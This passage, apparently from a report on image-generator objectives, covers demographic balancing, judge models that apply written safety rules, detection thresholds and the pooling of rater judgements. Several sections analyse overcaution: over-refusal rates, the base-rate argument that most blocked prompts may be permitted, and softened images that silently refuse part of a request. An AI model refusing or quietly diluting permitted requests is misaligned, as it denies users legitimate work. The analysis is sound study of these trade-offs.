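When $k=1$, the expected number of groups that appear among the $k$ pictures is 1 whatever the proportions are, so scoring pictures one at a time provides no signal towards balance. With four pictures and two groups, it is 1.34 for a 90/10 generator and 1.88 for a 50/50 one. For any $k$ above 1, equal shares give the highest value, although a KL penalty will stop training somewhat short of equal shares.

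Onoda and colleagues scored the results from 0, when every picture shows the same group, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. Their method raised the score by 0.22 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 on FLUX.1-dev. These figures come from three classifiers, two of which were not used in training, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from exploiting one classifier's errors.

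Other methods leave the generator's weights unchanged, so a new target needs no retraining. In *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) add small nudges to the denoising steps of a whole batch. They minimise the KL divergence from the batch's proportions to the target, plus a penalty on the total squared size of the nudges. The program generates the batch, works backwards from the divergence to improve every nudge, and repeats.

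Luan and colleagues tested this on face generators that take no prompt. They measured distance from the target as the share of pictures that would have to change group to match it.

| Target | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Two genders, equal | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Three age groups, equal | 0.21 | 0.023 |
| Four race classes, equal | 0.56 | 0.028 |
| Four race classes, 4:3:2:1 | 0.41 | 0.043 |
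| All 24 combinations, equal | 0.566 | 0.112 |

These results are for an ordinary diffusion model, and a flow-matching version did about as well. The usual score for distance from real images did not get worse. But the method takes extra computing for every batch, and it needs a fairly large batch to estimate the proportions, so it can't balance them when someone asks for a single picture.

The easiest approach is to rewrite the prompt. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) uses a language model to turn "a doctor" into several prompts that name different groups, then generates images from each prompt in the target proportions. For high-status occupations on one version of Stable Diffusion, this raised the share of people with dark skin from under 2% to 30%, against a target of a third. It is still essential to measure the output, because generators don't respond equally to all descriptions.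 An earlier method, EntiGen, far overshot the target, with dark skin on 77% to 93% of the people. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions on training images often mention dark skin but seldom light skin, so the words for light skin have little effect.

### Choosing the target

All these methods either need someone to supply the proportions or, like Chen and colleagues' method, have equal shares built in. The choice of proportions makes a large difference. When Nizam and Davis's language model looked up figures for doctors, it returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. Equal shares for the same four groups would make 25% of the doctors Black, and matching the American population would make about 13% of them Black.

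Equal shares are attractive because nobody becomes less visible when their group is small or when employers once kept them out. A user who types "a doctor" hasn't asked for the most common kind of doctor, and people of every group can be doctors. Equal shares also suit someone who generates a few pictures and wants a real choice between them.

But equality between categories depends on the choice of categories. Shen and colleagues put White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces in one class, so these groups share 25% of the pictures, while Indian faces get 25% to themselves. Onoda and colleagues use five classes, in which White and Latino faces get 20% each and Middle Eastern faces have no class. Neither list is obviously more equal than the other. Equal shares can also mislead. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, cite user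 studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how groups are distributed in reality. This is a reason to avoid stereotyped pictures, but equally a reason to worry about showing half of all pilots as women when the real figure in America is 9%.

Population shares give every person the same weight, whatever the categories, and they don't depend on who managed to enter a profession. But it is hard to decide which population to use. A generator may serve users in a hundred countries, and the shares for Nigeria, Japan and the world as a whole differ widely. Small groups would also appear rarely. One that makes up 5% of the population would be in only 19% of sets of four pictures, so most users would never see it unless they asked.

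Current occupational shares are accurate, which matters if the picture illustrates a report on the nursing workforce. Matching them can also require more correction than equal shares would. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that men appeared in 57.6% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for historically female occupations, so matching the workforce there would raise the share of women well above half. Generators' output correlates with workforce figures but often doesn't match them. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between the share of women that two generators drew in each occupation and the share in American labour statistics. A generator can reach such a correlation while exaggerating every difference between occupations, and Smith and colleagues note that in the same study only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage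 points of the real share.

The objection to using occupational shares as targets is that they reflect past exclusion. For many other prompts, comparable statistics don't exist or would be a poor guide. Nizam and Davis refuse to use arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime" because these partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. Their program defaults to equal shares of six skin tones instead. This choice is sensible, but it is a moral judgement about which statistics should count, which no classifier or optimiser could have made.

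The remaining option is to set no target, and there are good reasons to be cautious about setting one. A developer has no special authority to decide how often each group should appear, and users who care can write "a woman doctor". A badly applied target can also override what the user asked for, as happened with Gemini's historical pictures. But without a target, the generator will still draw doctors in some proportion, and tuning on preference scores can shift that proportion without anyone deciding that it should. The work of specifying a group in the prompt also falls mainly on people whom the default leaves out.

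No single target suits every use. Equal shares seem best for a set of options, and occupational shares for a picture meant to describe the workforce, but the same prompt can serve both purposes. Nizam and Davis therefore let the user choose, and their program records the target and its sources so that others can check them. They acknowledge that a user could choose a target that excludes a group.

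A target also needs a tolerance, because no finite set of pictures will match it exactly. Smith and colleagues found that most researchers measure the distance from an ideal without specifying how much distance is acceptable. The tolerance determines how many pictures the developer has to test. With 60 pictures, a perfectly balanced generator can easily show anything from 37% to 63% women. To check that the share is within five points of 50%, with the usual 95% confidence, a developer needs nearly 400 pictures for each prompt.

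### Guessing attributes from faces

The target controls only what the classifier measures, and classifiers can be much less accurate for some groups than for others. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on generated faces. One of them, DeepFace, correctly classified the gender of at least 98.5% of male faces, but only 68.7% of the women Stable Diffusion 2.1 had drawn as "happy" and 11.3% of those it had drawn as "unhappy". If a developer used DeepFace to balance a prompt about unhappy people, it would count only about 11% of the faces as women even if the generator drew nothing but women. Optimizing the objective would keep pushing the generator to draw more women without reaching the target.

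Training can also exploit such mistakes. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the denoising network, the gender gap fell to 0.22, but the classifier's gender label for some faces now differed from the lead author's, which is a case of over-optimising a fairness measure. They recommend fine-tuning the part of the generator that processes the prompt, which gave nearly the same gap and made over-optimisation less likely.

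Even an accurate classifier influences how the generated people look. Shen and colleagues' loss is lowest when the classifier is certain, so it favours faces with typical features over faces that are harder to classify. Luan and colleagues instead average the classifier's probabilities, so ambiguous faces can meet the target. If every face in a batch scored 50% "woman" and 50% "man", the average would match an equal target, even if every image showed the same ambiguous face.

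High agreement between human raters doesn't settle the matter either. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers agreed closely about the gender of generated people, mainly because the images showed such stereotypical men and women.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their categories leave out non-binary people and people of mixed race, and may marginalise anyone with unusual facial features. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) avoids a fixed list of labels by finding clusters of similar pictures and setting proportions for the clusters. This removes one source of arbitrary categories, but a person still has to look at the clusters and decide which matter. In one example, the target still used the familiar gender categories, with 70% male and 30% female.

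### Combinations of attributes

Two genders, four race classes and two age bands make 16 combinations. Shen and colleagues used batches of 40 pictures for the age experiment, an average of 2.5 per combination. Only a quarter of the people were meant to be old, so each combination that includes old age should appear an average of 1.25 times per batch. With so few pictures, chance strongly affects whether a group seems to be missing. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, so adding visible disability and headscarves would make 64.

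Balancing each attribute separately is easier, but it can leave whole combinations empty, as in the example of young white women and old Black men. Balancing all the combinations together avoids this but is harder to do accurately. In the table from Luan and colleagues, their method came within 0.028 of the target for race alone, but only within 0.112 for all 24 combinations at once.

Pictures of several people raise a further problem, because a set can contain equal numbers of men and women even if every picture shows only men or only women. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found that methods which apply one correction to the whole scene tend to make the people within a picture more alike. In at least one case, each picture had less variety than with no correction. Their method instead locates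 each person partway through the denoising and steers each one separately. This produced varied groups while keeping the overall balance competitive with other methods.

### Deciding when a target applies

A developer has to decide which prompts each target covers. If a target covers all prompts taken together, a generator can meet it while still showing mostly men in some professions and mostly women in others. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found men in 61.0% of all pictures, but in 93.0% of those for stereotypically male professions and 22.5% of those for stereotypically female ones. Meeting a target of 50% overall would require only a small change and could leave the gap between the two groups of professions nearly as wide.

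Testing only neutral prompts can miss bias. Chen and colleagues examined eight generators and found that most seemed fair on prompts like "a person" but not when the prompt included words such as "aggressive", "poor" or "professional". They therefore take the geometric mean of the score for the neutral prompt and a score from near the bottom of the range for the loaded prompts, so that a good score on one can't make up for a very poor score on the other.

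The target should also not apply when the prompt already specifies who should appear. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) includes a gate that checks whether a prompt names the attribute being balanced. If it does, the program leaves the picture alone. Otherwise, it removes the existing signal for that attribute inside the network and inserts one chosen to fit the target. On four generators, the method reduced the average gap between groups by up to 87%, with little effect on image quality. Such a gate should handle "a female nurse" well, but it would need some knowledge of history to handle "a medieval pope", which implies a man without saying so.

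### Equal numbers and unequal portrayal

A generator can meet a proportion target exactly and still portray the groups differently. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes a study of more than 15,000 pictures from DALL·E 2, an earlier OpenAI generator. In occupations dominated by women, DALL·E 2 drew women smiling or with their heads tilted down more often than it drew men that way.

The formula for the ideal bonus shows why balancing the numbers doesn't change how women are depicted. It multiplies the probability of every picture of a woman by the same factor, so the mix of pictures within that group stays the same. Suppose a generator draws 10 women in 100 pictures of doctors, and 9 of them are smiling sweetly at the camera. After a perfect correction to equal shares, it draws 50 women, 45 of them smiling sweetly, so it meets the target but produces five times as many stereotyped pictures.

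Other faults don't show up in a count either. Smith and colleagues describe generators that turned "boy feeding woman" into a woman feeding a boy, and others that drew white torsos with Black limbs. A developer could treat smiling as another attribute and require the same share of smiles among women and men, as Shen and colleagues did with age. This would double the number of combinations again and help only with stereotypes that someone has already noticed and built a classifier to detect.

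## Written rules applied by a judge model

A judge model, usually a vision-language model, checks whether an image breaks a written rule. Suppose a developer notices that a generator draws female doctors smiling at the camera and male doctors examining patients. The developer can describe this fault in a sentence and use that sentence almost unchanged as the rule, which is much faster than building a classifier. The goal stays in ordinary language, and only the judge model's output is a number.

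The developer first writes a policy, then breaks it into questions. If a hospital wants pictures that show its staff as competent, the questions might include "Is the doctor doing something that belongs to the job?" and "Is she holding the instrument the right way up?" The judge model answers the questions for each prompt and image, and developers can use the answers to block the image, to sort training data, or as a reward for fine-tuning. Ban and colleagues used written checks as a fine-tuning reward, combined with a preference score.

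If the reward is the share of questions that an image passes, it is another weighted sum, and an image that demeans somebody can make up the lost reward with good lighting. A developer can avoid this by setting the whole reward to zero when an image breaks a serious rule. Training also pushes the generator towards any image that the judge model wrongly approves. A filter doesn't change the generator, so it creates less of this pressure, although users can still reword a prompt until an image gets through.

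### From a vague rule to a checkable one

*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) presents a method called CLUE, which needs no images labelled by people. It starts from a list of safety rules, called a constitution and written $G$. For an image $x$, the judge has to produce

$$A(x,G)\to(s,R)$$

where $s$ is "safe" or "unsafe" and $R$ lists the rules that the image breaks. With this list, a reviewer who disagrees with a verdict can see which rule to look at.

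CLUE rewrites rules before applying them, because a rule such as "should not depict sexual content" leaves many borderline cases that even human experts struggle to decide. The rewritten rules use conditions that anyone can check by looking at the image. For example, one forbids people from having their legs spread at an angle of more than 90 degrees, and the user can change that angle.

Two people with a protractor would mostly agree about the angle, but they would no longer be deciding whether the picture is sexual:

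| Picture | "No sexual content", as most people would read it | "No more than 90 degrees" |
|---|---|---|
| A gymnast doing the splits | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A woman giving birth, in a midwifery textbook | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A couple having sex under a sheet, legs together | Forbidden | Allowed |

Changing the number doesn't help much. At 120 degrees, the condition still forbids the gymnast and now allows some explicit poses that it used to catch. The angle is a proxy for sexual content, just as the cost of past care was a proxy for medical need in the American healthcare programmes. A developer could add an exception for sport, dance and medicine, but the judge model would then have to decide whether a pole dancer counts as a dancer, which makes the rule vague again. Further conditions could catch the couple under the sheet but would also cause more mistakes.

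A developer can also split a condition into smaller questions. For the angle, the judge model could first check whether the picture shows a person, then whether both legs are visible, and only then whether the angle exceeds 90 degrees. A picture of a mountain needs only the first question. But the judge detects a violation only if it answers all three correctly. If it answers each one correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it detects about 91% of violations.

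False alarms add up across rules because the judge labels an image unsafe if it breaks any one of them. With 20 rules and a false alarm rate of 1% for each, the judge would flag about 18% of harmless images. Keeping the total at 2% would require a rate of only about 0.1% per rule. Precise rules make each verdict easier to check, but a long list of them requires a very accurate judge.

The formula for CLUE also leaves out the prompt. The judge model receives the image of the woman giving birth but not the request for a midwifery textbook illustration, so it has to infer the purpose from the image, perhaps from the delivery room.

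### LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma

Some developers train a model specifically to judge images. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of judge models built around a list of safety categories that each user can customise. Human experts gave every training image a safety rating, a category and a written rationale. The researchers also altered training examples to support context-dependent judgements. A newspaper archive and a children's app could then use the same judge model, with the archive permitting war photographs that the app forbids.

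Helff and colleagues report that LlavaGuard was more accurate than other safeguards and general vision-language models, and better at handling different policies. They used it to label large datasets and to moderate image generators. The LlavaGuard models have between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and size affects how much computation a judge needs to check every image. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest count as about 4 billion images a week.

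*ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge model with 4 billion parameters, built on Google's open model Gemma 3. Its developers trained it partly on images generated to be difficult to classify, and they report that it classifies images better than the models they compared it with. *Safer and Multimodal*, a post for developers by Zeng, Mullins and colleagues, recommends it for filtering the output of image generators or the images that users give to vision-language models. The model checks for a few main categories of harm, and the team hoped to cover more later. If someone adds a sentence to a policy, a judge model may not apply it well without further training.

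### Which rules OpenAI changed

OpenAI's documents show how a written policy changes as generators improve. In March 2025, the company added a new image generator to ChatGPT, based on its model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) explains that the generator created new risks because it could produce photorealistic pictures, transform pictures that users uploaded, and follow detailed instructions. Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* reported that the new system was also meant to have fewer content restrictions. The addendum included measures of unsafe output, over-refusal (turning down requests that the policy permits), and the diversity of the people shown.

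A year later, OpenAI added a rule about biology. According to its *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (21 April 2026), testers asked the generator for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a beginner make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found a few of the results accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had its judge model apply it to everything users put in and everything the generator produced. OpenAI tested the judge on 772 images of this kind and found it about as accurate as the equivalent checks on text.

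OpenAI kept the rule for Images 2.5 in September as a precaution, although the new models did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. In the test for that threshold, the generator had to draw its reasoning and final answer inside a picture, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Keeping the rule means accepting some needless refusals of biology pictures to guard against a danger that the test did not find.

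In the April version, the judge model was trained on content policies. By September, its training also covered the intent behind prompts, and a new check examined each uploaded picture together with the request to edit it. A photograph of a politician and the request "put him in handcuffs" are each harmless alone, but together they can produce a defamatory picture. OpenAI says the main new risk of both versions is greater realism, which makes deepfakes more convincing.

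OpenAI has also changed what it counts as a failure. It used to check whether an image matched a category on a list, and now gives more weight to whether the image is likely to do harm. This should reduce false alarms, such as flagging a harmless drawing of a wound in a first-aid manual because it matches "gore". But "likely to do harm" is much vaguer than "shows a wound", so the result depends more on the model doing the grading.

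### What the tests measure

The April card has the most detailed results. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images and used a separate grader model to decide which images broke the policy. It then counted how many of those images its checks would have caught, in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode that reasons before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
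| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of these, caught by the check on the image | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden images missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In thinking mode, the checks missed three times as large a share of the forbidden images, but forbidden images that got past the checks made up about the same share of all images. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn forbidden requests into harmless images, so the checks had fewer forbidden images to catch. A detection rate is therefore a poor guide to safety unless the reader also knows how often the generator produces forbidden images.

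The grader is a judge model, which limits what these figures can prove. OpenAI ran it with a lot of reasoning and took the consensus of ten judgements for each image. The consensus removes random errors, but a model that misreads a rule will probably do so all ten times. If the grader missed 5% of the forbidden images in standard mode, there were about 721 of them instead of 685. If the checks also missed those 36, the true detection rate would be 91%.

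The April and September cards give no figures for over-refusal or diversity, both of which the 2025 addendum measured. Both tests use only prompts designed to break the rules, so a filter that blocked every prompt would get a perfect score.

Google includes over-refusal among its safety measures, at least for models that write text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* covers "unjustified refusals", measured with borderline prompts that the model should answer. The card gives a change of −10.4%, from which readers can't work out how often the model still refuses. For images, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, from February 2026, describes safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a more recent card for the image generator Nano Banana 2.1, updated on 6 October 2026.

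Outside tests of an earlier Google generator, Nano Banana Pro, were less reassuring. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that 52% of Nano Banana Pro's responses to a set of risky prompts were safe, versus 40% for a competitor, Seedream 4.5. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's 99% because the prompts and grading were different. The more useful finding is that Seedream 4.5 either blocked a request or produced something highly toxic, while Nano Banana Pro tended to alter the request and produce a milder image.

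Softening a picture usually serves the user better than refusing, but it can hide over-refusal. If a history teacher asks for a picture of a field hospital in 1916 and gets a tidy ward with no injuries, the request has been partly refused. The teacher may not notice, and a test that counts only refusals would score the result as a success.

The same generator could be too strict and too lax at once. Mint's *Nano Banana Pro is now generating fake Aadhaar and PAN cards* describes users' complaints that the generator refused requests as "sexually suggestive" or "sensitive content". Mint's journalists then asked it for fake Indian identity cards, and it made them without objection. These anecdotes don't establish how often either error occurs, but they suggest that making the whole system stricter or more lenient would not have been enough. A stricter filter would have refused more suggestive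 pictures and might still have passed the identity cards, if no rule covered them or the judge failed to apply one that did.

### Why most blocked prompts may be permitted ones

Even an accurate judge model makes most of its blocking decisions wrongly if forbidden prompts are rare. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 breaks the rules, and the judge detects 95% of those but also flags 2% of the permitted ones. Out of a million prompts:

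- 1,000 are forbidden, and the judge blocks 950 of them and misses 50.
- 999,000 are permitted, and the judge blocks 19,980 of them.

The judge blocks 20,930 prompts in all, and the share of these that were permitted is

$$\frac{0.02\times 999{,}000}{0.02\times 999{,}000+0.95\times 1{,}000}\approx 95\%$$

At 4 billion images a week and one prompt per image, this judge would reject about 80 million permitted requests and allow 200,000 forbidden ones.

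The same judge, with the same accuracy, would look much better on a test made of difficult prompts, because more of the images would break the policy. In OpenAI's standard-mode test, 22% of the images did. At that rate, if a judge caught 95% of violations and wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable images, 93% of the images it blocked would be real violations.

If a judge model returns a probability, the developer can choose the threshold above which it blocks a prompt. The next table assumes that the judge's scores for permitted and forbidden prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the 95% and 2% figures above.

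| Share of forbidden prompts detected | Forbidden prompts missed, per million | Permitted prompts blocked, per million | Share of blocked prompts that were permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 108 | 18% |
| 80% | 200 | 2,100 | 73% |
| 95% | 50 | 20,000 | 95% |
| 99% | 10 | 85,000 | 99% |

Raising detection from 50% to 80% wrongly blocks about 7 more prompts for each additional forbidden one caught. The figure is about 119 for going from 80% to 95%, and more than 1,600 for going from 95% to 99%. Choosing a threshold therefore sets a trade-off between harm and over-refusal, as choosing the weights in a weighted sum does, even though the policy is written entirely in words. A developer who picks 95% over 80% because it sounds high has accepted more than 100 wrongful refusals for each additional forbidden prompt caught, without discussing that trade-off.

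The acceptable number of wrongly refused pictures depends on the rule. Nearly everyone would accept 1,600 wrong refusals to prevent one sexual image of a child, and the law may leave the developer little choice. Few would accept that many to prevent one tasteless joke about a politician. A single threshold for the whole policy is therefore hard to defend. If the judge's output identifies the rule at stake, the developer can set a separate threshold for each rule.

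Using two checks changes the balance between detection and false alarms in a way that depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose each has 95% detection and 2% false alarms, and their errors are independent. Blocking a prompt when either check flags it raises detection to 99.75% but nearly doubles false alarms, to 3.96%. Blocking only when both flag it lowers detection to 90% and cuts false alarms to 0.04%, and fewer than a third of the blocked prompts would then be permitted ones. OpenAI blocks when either check flags a prompt. That suits a company worried mainly about forbidden images, and it makes the missing figures for over-refusal more important.

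Real errors are unlikely to be independent. In OpenAI's standard-mode test, the checks together missed 3.9% of the forbidden images, whereas independent checks would have missed 2.9%. False alarms probably overlap too, since a picture of a breastfeeding mother that one judge wrongly flags may well be flagged by the next. A second judge would then remove fewer false alarms than the calculation suggests, and an appeal to a person may be worth more.

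### Where the vagueness goes

The best argument for written rules is that non-engineers can debate them. A doctor can object to a ban on nudity that would cover anatomical drawings, but she could not interpret the 27 billion parameters in a preference model. Written rules are also easy to revise. OpenAI responded to the expert's findings on biology by writing a policy and having a judge model apply it, while a developer with only a preference score would have needed new comparisons and another round of training. Rules can also depend on context, permitting blood in a first-aid manual but forbidding it in a picture meant to humiliate someone.

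The rules are not always public. OpenAI publishes failure rates for categories such as "hate" and "political", but its card doesn't include the judge model's instructions. A footnote lists religious figures and religious satire among the remaining categories to guard against. Religious satire has a long history and is legal in many countries, so readers would want to know which kinds OpenAI forbids. Helff and colleagues, by contrast, released their dataset and model weights, so outsiders can test how LlavaGuard applies a rule.

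The more serious objection is that a vague goal stays vague when written in plain language, which leaves its interpretation to the judge model. If the policy forbids "disrespectful" pictures of religious figures, the limit is whatever the judge classifies as disrespectful, and that depends on its training data and on choices its developers may never have written down. If the company installs a new judge, what the policy forbids can change even though nobody has edited the text.

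OpenAI's grader and its image check both apply the company's policy, but the check passed 87 of the 685 standard-mode images that the grader classified as forbidden. Some of these disagreements were probably vision errors, such as missing a weapon in the background. Others may have come from different interpretations of the policy, but OpenAI's totals don't separate the two.

CLUE uses precise conditions to remove room for interpretation, but the gymnast example shows the drawback of this approach. Precise conditions work best when the content to be avoided is visible and definite, such as a particular extremist symbol. For "respectful" or "demeaning", a developer probably has to accept a vague rule and monitor how the judge interprets it. Written rationales help a little, though a model can produce a plausible reason that didn't affect its verdict.

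A collection of decided cases is more reliable. People discuss a few hundred difficult images, record their verdicts and reasons, and test every new judge model on the collection before it goes into use. The test shows when the meaning of a rule has shifted. If last year's judge allowed a cartoon of a bishop and this year's blocks it, someone at the company has to decide which applied the rule correctly. The test can't show that the original verdicts were fair, or that a more varied group of people would have reached them.

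## Whose judgement the objective records

Preference scores, safety labels and collections of decided cases all record the views of the people who produced them. With different raters, the same training method would steer the image generator toward a different goal. The size of the difference depends on how much people disagree and on the rule that combines their answers into one number.

### How 637 raters judged 1,000 pictures

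Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement for generated pictures in *Whose View of Safety?*. Their dataset, DIVE, contains judgements on 1,000 pictures, each shown with its prompt. They recruited 637 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and balanced them across 30 combinations of gender (two), age band (three) and ethnicity (five). An average of 32 people rated each picture on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", giving both their own view and how they thought others would see it.

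The raters' agreement beyond chance was only 0.24 out of a possible 1. Rastogi and colleagues took the pictures for DIVE from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people look for innocent-sounding prompts that produce harmful pictures. Five policy raters, who are trained to judge images by a written safety policy, had already checked each picture. The researchers gave priority to pictures that had divided opinion, so the figure doesn't describe agreement on ordinary pictures. The person who submitted the picture and all five policy raters agreed that it was unsafe for 44% of the original collection, but for only 5.5% of DIVE.

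The differences between groups were statistically significant but modest:

| Groups compared | Average harm to self (0 to 4) | Chance that the first group's rater scores higher, harm to self | The same, harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 57% | 53% |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 0.97 and 0.96 | 50.3% | 50.2% |

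The chances come from a statistic that normally counts a tie as half, so 50% means no difference. A rater's gender or ethnicity is therefore a weak predictor of how that person will judge a particular picture.

Small differences between people can still change the verdict of a small panel. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then comparing each panel's average score with a threshold. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels were each likely to flag 24 to 28 that a panel of other raters would pass. That is about 6% of the category, though the share would probably be lower for pictures chosen at random.

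### Pictures that policy raters and judge models passed

The study also compared these raters with three ordinary safety checks: a majority vote of the policy raters, and the judge models LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2. All three checks passed 68% of the pictures in the bias category, 38% of the explicit ones and 35% of the violent ones. Measured against the diverse raters' most common score, all three missed many biased pictures. Policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on explicit and violent pictures, while ShieldGemma 2 did better only on explicit ones.

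Prompts in the bias category included "beautiful secretary" and "a group of typical scientists". *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the study, quotes a rater who objected that a secretary "does not have to be a woman". It also found that 25% of the pictures were safe according to most policy raters but unsafe according to the diverse raters.

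The selection of pictures inflates this figure. For 36% of the pictures in DIVE, all five policy raters had said "safe" and only the person who submitted the picture had said "unsafe", so the sample contained many possible misses. The comparison also used the higher of each rater's two harm scores, which makes a picture more likely to count as unsafe. However, the diverse raters considered some violent pictures safe that policy raters had marked unsafe.

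It is also unclear whether a policy rater who approved the image of the beautiful secretary made a mistake. If the written policy permits mild stereotypes, the rater applied it correctly, and the diverse raters are objecting to the policy. The researchers had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of background. Either way, a developer who trained a judge model on more labels from the same policy raters would reproduce their verdicts on stereotypes.

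### Criteria chosen by residents

A developer can ask the people affected what matters to them, instead of asking more people to apply a company's idea of harm. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this for pictures of public spaces in Montreal, which architects and planners might use to discuss a new park or square. Over two years, they worked with 30 community organisations, including neighbourhood councils, religious groups and charities for disabled people.

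In six workshops, participants described their reactions to pictures of existing public spaces. This produced 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. Participants and researchers merged these into 35 criteria, then into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen people then compared pairs of pictures generated by Stable Diffusion XL. They used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one picture on each of three randomly chosen criteria, because judging all six at once was too tiring.

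The researchers tuned the generator on 35,510 of these annotations with direct preference optimisation, which needs one winner for each pair. When an annotator preferred different pictures on different criteria, the researchers chose the picture preferred on the majority of criteria. Suppose one picture of a park has better seating and more flowers, and the other has a ramp. An annotator may prefer the first for comfort and invitingness and the second for accessibility. The first picture then wins by two votes to one, even if the annotator uses a wheelchair and couldn't enter the park it shows.

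In about 2,200 new comparisons, annotators preferred the tuned generator 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times (the figures are rounded). The tuned generator therefore won 70% of the comparisons in which annotators had a preference, but they had none in about half of all comparisons. It drew clearer paths and seating, but didn't consistently add ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. Annotators preferred it more strongly on comfort and invitingness, and were more often neutral on inclusivity and diversity.

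These results show that a small group can move a generator towards its own criteria, but not why accessibility features remained unreliable. The majority vote may have discarded the relevant preferences, or the generator may have had too few examples of ramps to learn from. Two annotators who joined after the main workshops showed no clear preference for the tuned model. The workshops may therefore have influenced what the others looked for, but two people are too few to tell.

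### What pooling does to a split vote

Combining the answers of many people raises similar problems. Suppose 100 raters see three pictures of a public square. Picture A shows an open square, B shows a square with trees, and C is a slightly blurred copy of B. From best to worst, 51 raters rank them A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. Picture A wins every majority vote, because the same 51 people prefer it to both B and C.

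A developer who fits one Bradley–Terry score to all the choices gets a different winner. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are:

| Picture | Result against the other two | Borda points | Fitted score, with A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51–49 against B, 51–49 against C | 102 | 0 |
| B | 49–51 against A, 100–0 against C | 149 | 0.71 |
| C | 49–51 against A, 0–100 against B | 49 | −0.80 |

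The fitted scores predict that 67% of people prefer B to A, although only 49% do. The formula has to place all three pictures on one scale, and because everyone prefers B to C, B's score ends up above A's.

The Borda points come from the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives each picture two points for a first place and one for a second. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled score of this kind puts the options in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, so their rankings tend to match the Borda count but may differ from it.

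B may be the better choice if everyone has to look at the same picture, because nobody ranks it last and 49 people rank A last. But B leads only because the dataset includes C, the blurred copy. Without C, A would lead B by 0.04. A developer can therefore raise the score of the best version of a picture by including several poor versions of it, without any rater changing their mind.

Pooling also records which picture people prefer but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, while the few who need the grant need it badly. Training on all the users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

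The same can happen with a stereotyped picture. Suppose 80 people like it slightly better than the alternative, a gain of 1 each, and 20 find it degrading, a loss of 10 each. The total effect is a loss of 120. The comparisons record only an 80–20 split, so the stereotype's fitted score is higher by log 4, about 1.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

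Training can then exaggerate the majority's preference until the generator draws almost nothing else. If the reference model draws the two pictures equally often, the formula for $p^*$ has the generator draw the stereotype 80% of the time at β = 1, which matches its share of the vote. At β = 0.2, the generator draws it 99.9% of the time, and the fifth of raters who preferred the other picture have almost no influence on the output.

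The Borda count can also reward dishonest answers. If the 51 people who favour the open square falsely claim to prefer the blurred trees to the sharp ones, A gets 102 points, C gets 100 and B gets 98, so A wins. Paid raters who never learn how a company uses their answers have little reason to lie in this way, but people organising a campaign to influence a public leaderboard or a safety policy might do so.

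### What Arrow's theorem rules out

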